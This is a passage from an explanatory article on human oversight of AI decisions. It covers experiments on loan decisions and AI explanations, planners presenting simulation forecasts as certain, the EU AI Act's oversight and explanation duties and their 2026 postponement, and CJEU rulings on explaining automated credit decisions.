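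Some participants received a fixed bonus, and others received one only if the loan was repaid. According to Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, the bonuses were 50 cents and one dollar. Many participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's rating, and some first chose whether to see the rating itself.

*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose pay depended on repayment were more likely to want the prediction and less likely to want the explanation. Altiorem puts the difference for explanations at 8.8 percentage points.

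People seem to have avoided learning that their profitable choice might be discriminatory. Chan also ran a version that replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), specifies whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. In that version, the difference between the two pay schemes almost disappeared. Someone who earns money only when a loan is repaid will probably follow the prediction anyway, but if people had avoided explanations just because they had no use for them, they should have avoided them in this version too.

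They had some reason to expect that knowing whether race and gender played a part would be uncomfortable. When explanations showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for their race or gender, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Other participants could cut the bonuses of people who had made selfish decisions. Altiorem reports that these penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out.

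A second experiment found that people also undervalue explanations when no moral question is involved. The AI had labelled a loan "high risk", possibly because the borrower had spent two years out of work. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

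The amount participants would pay for the explanation then fell by 25.6%, although the explanation should have become more valuable to them. If it showed that the gap was the reason for the label, they could discount the label, because they now knew that the AI had misread the gap. The amount rose by 23.7% only when the researchers walked them through this reasoning. A loan officer who knows something the system doesn't may therefore be the least likely to ask what the system based its estimate on.

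The participants were not professional loan officers, and their bonuses were tiny. A real officer could lose a job over discrimination, which might make them more or less willing to read the explanations. Even so, the results suggest that a bank cannot assume its staff read explanations just because the software offers them. It could have someone whose pay does not depend on loan repayment examine them instead.

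Reading the explanations may not be enough either. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) also used loan decisions, with predictions from models that were biased by gender, either directly or through a stand-in for it. People working with the AI made fairer decisions than the AI alone. But adding explanations to a warning about the model's bias was not an effective way to make those decisions fairer.

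### Experts who present forecasts as facts

Decision-makers often get AI results through an expert, who can make them look more certain than they are. Leonardi and Leavell (2026), in *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, call this "artificial certainty". They studied two regional planning organisations in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, a simulation program that draws on machine learning to predict how a policy will affect an area over 20 years, in some cases down to individual plots of land.

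*Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) reports research in which Ocean's and Mountain's planners used the model differently. Ocean's planners showed the public detailed three-dimensional scenes, stressed how sophisticated the model was and said what "will happen". Mountain's planners used ordinary charts with less detail, kept the model separate from discussions of what residents wanted and treated it as one tool among several.

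At Ocean, people became absorbed in the software's scenes and began to treat them as the future itself. The scenes looked so clear that people saw little need for planners to interpret them, and the planners lost influence. Mountain's audiences continued to see the forecasts as uncertain, and its planners kept their authority. Part of the problem was that the software made its most speculative forecasts look as polished as its most reliable ones.

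The research draws on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation, so it describes the two organisations in depth. But two organisations can differ in many ways besides their graphics. The researchers studied what happened to the planners' authority, and nobody will know for years which organisation made better plans.

Keeping experts in charge also does not by itself inform the public. Mountain's planners preserved doubt partly by limiting how far lay people took part in the modelling. A resident who never sees the forecast for their own street cannot notice if it is wrong. The layered approach proposed by Hughes and colleagues seems better here, because it leaves detail out of the summary but makes it available to anyone who asks.

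A planner can also be open about uncertainty by showing five scenes of the city in 2046 instead of one, each based on equally reasonable assumptions about jobs and house prices. If a new railway station is busy in all five, the case for building it does not depend on the forecast being exact. If it is busy in only two, councillors can see which assumptions they would be relying on if they built it.

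### What European law requires

The European Union has gone further than most governments in turning these ideas into legal duties. Its AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as credit scoring, exam marking and software that sorts job applications (European Commission, *AI Act*). The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, so it would not cover intelligence work like that in the British study even if Britain were still in the EU.

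Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

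Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of most kinds of high-risk system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Such an explanation is closer to Weber's note than to a chart of Shapley values.

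In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some duties under the EU AI Act, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. The duties for uses such as credit scoring, due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028. The requirements for human oversight have not changed.

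The amendment also weakened the duty on AI literacy, which had applied since February 2025. Organisations originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy", but now they have to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy. Legislators gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

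| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human oversight of high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2028 for regulated products |
| AI literacy of staff | Applies now, in its weaker form |
| Explanation under the AI Act | Originally due in August 2026, but depends on the high-risk category, whose rules have been postponed |
| Information about automated decisions under data protection law | Applies now |

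Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. The amendment mostly postponed those requirements, which Raposo says does not fix the problem.

#### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

For now, a refused borrower's strongest right comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer as unable to pay.

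The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that saying how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

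The court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation. A borrower can use it to learn whether paying off their debts would secure the loan, which the Shapley values in the earlier example could not show. But one such explanation reveals little about how a complex system treats anyone else, so it can't show whether the system discriminates.

The right is meant for decisions made by machines alone. The earlier *SCHUFA* ruling of 2023 extended it to credit scores that a lender "draws strongly" on, even if a loan officer formally makes the decision. As a result, an applicant's rights depend on how much the officer defers to the score. If the officer weighs the evidence independently, the decision may fall outside the rule. Neither the applicant nor the court can easily tell how much the officer relied on the score.

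### Do these duties fit how people behave?

The main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people find and contest mistakes, so the finding that explanations barely improve accuracy is not a reason to reject it. The right is also consistent with Chan's results. Loan officers may prefer not to know why the system refused someone, but the person refused has good reason to ask.

Its weakness is that the applicant has to rely on the organisation's account and, like the loan officer, cannot tell whether it is faithful. Regulators could check by testing the system on paired applications.

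The Act's approach to human oversight fits the evidence less well. The Act is right to name automation bias, but knowing about a bias does not make someone good at spotting wrong recommendations. The lesson on ChatGPT's limitations did not noticeably improve the Estonian students' ability to spot them. Even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study, who would meet any reasonable standard of competence, often gave wrong ratings when the suggestion was wrong.

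Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often overseers reject wrong recommendations. A bank could measure this by mixing old applications with known outcomes into its officers' work and attaching wrong recommendations to some of them. Airports test security staff similarly, by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of harmless bags. If the officers accepted 70% of the wrong recommendations, the bank could not honestly present their review as a safeguard, even if it met the requirements on paper.

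The weakening of the literacy duty may matter less than it seems, because general lessons about AI have had mixed results. Officers would probably gain more from learning where their own system fails, which neither version of the duty specifically requires. But legislators relaxed the duty because of its cost, not because they had evidence that general lessons don't work.

The Act's rules on records are useful but modest. High-risk systems must log their operation automatically, and the organisations using them must generally keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. A company that sorts job applications with AI may need longer than that to learn whether the people it hired are performing well. If it has deleted the logs by then, it can't compare the recommendations with the results, and its managers will have no record to cite when they need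 to justify relying on the system.
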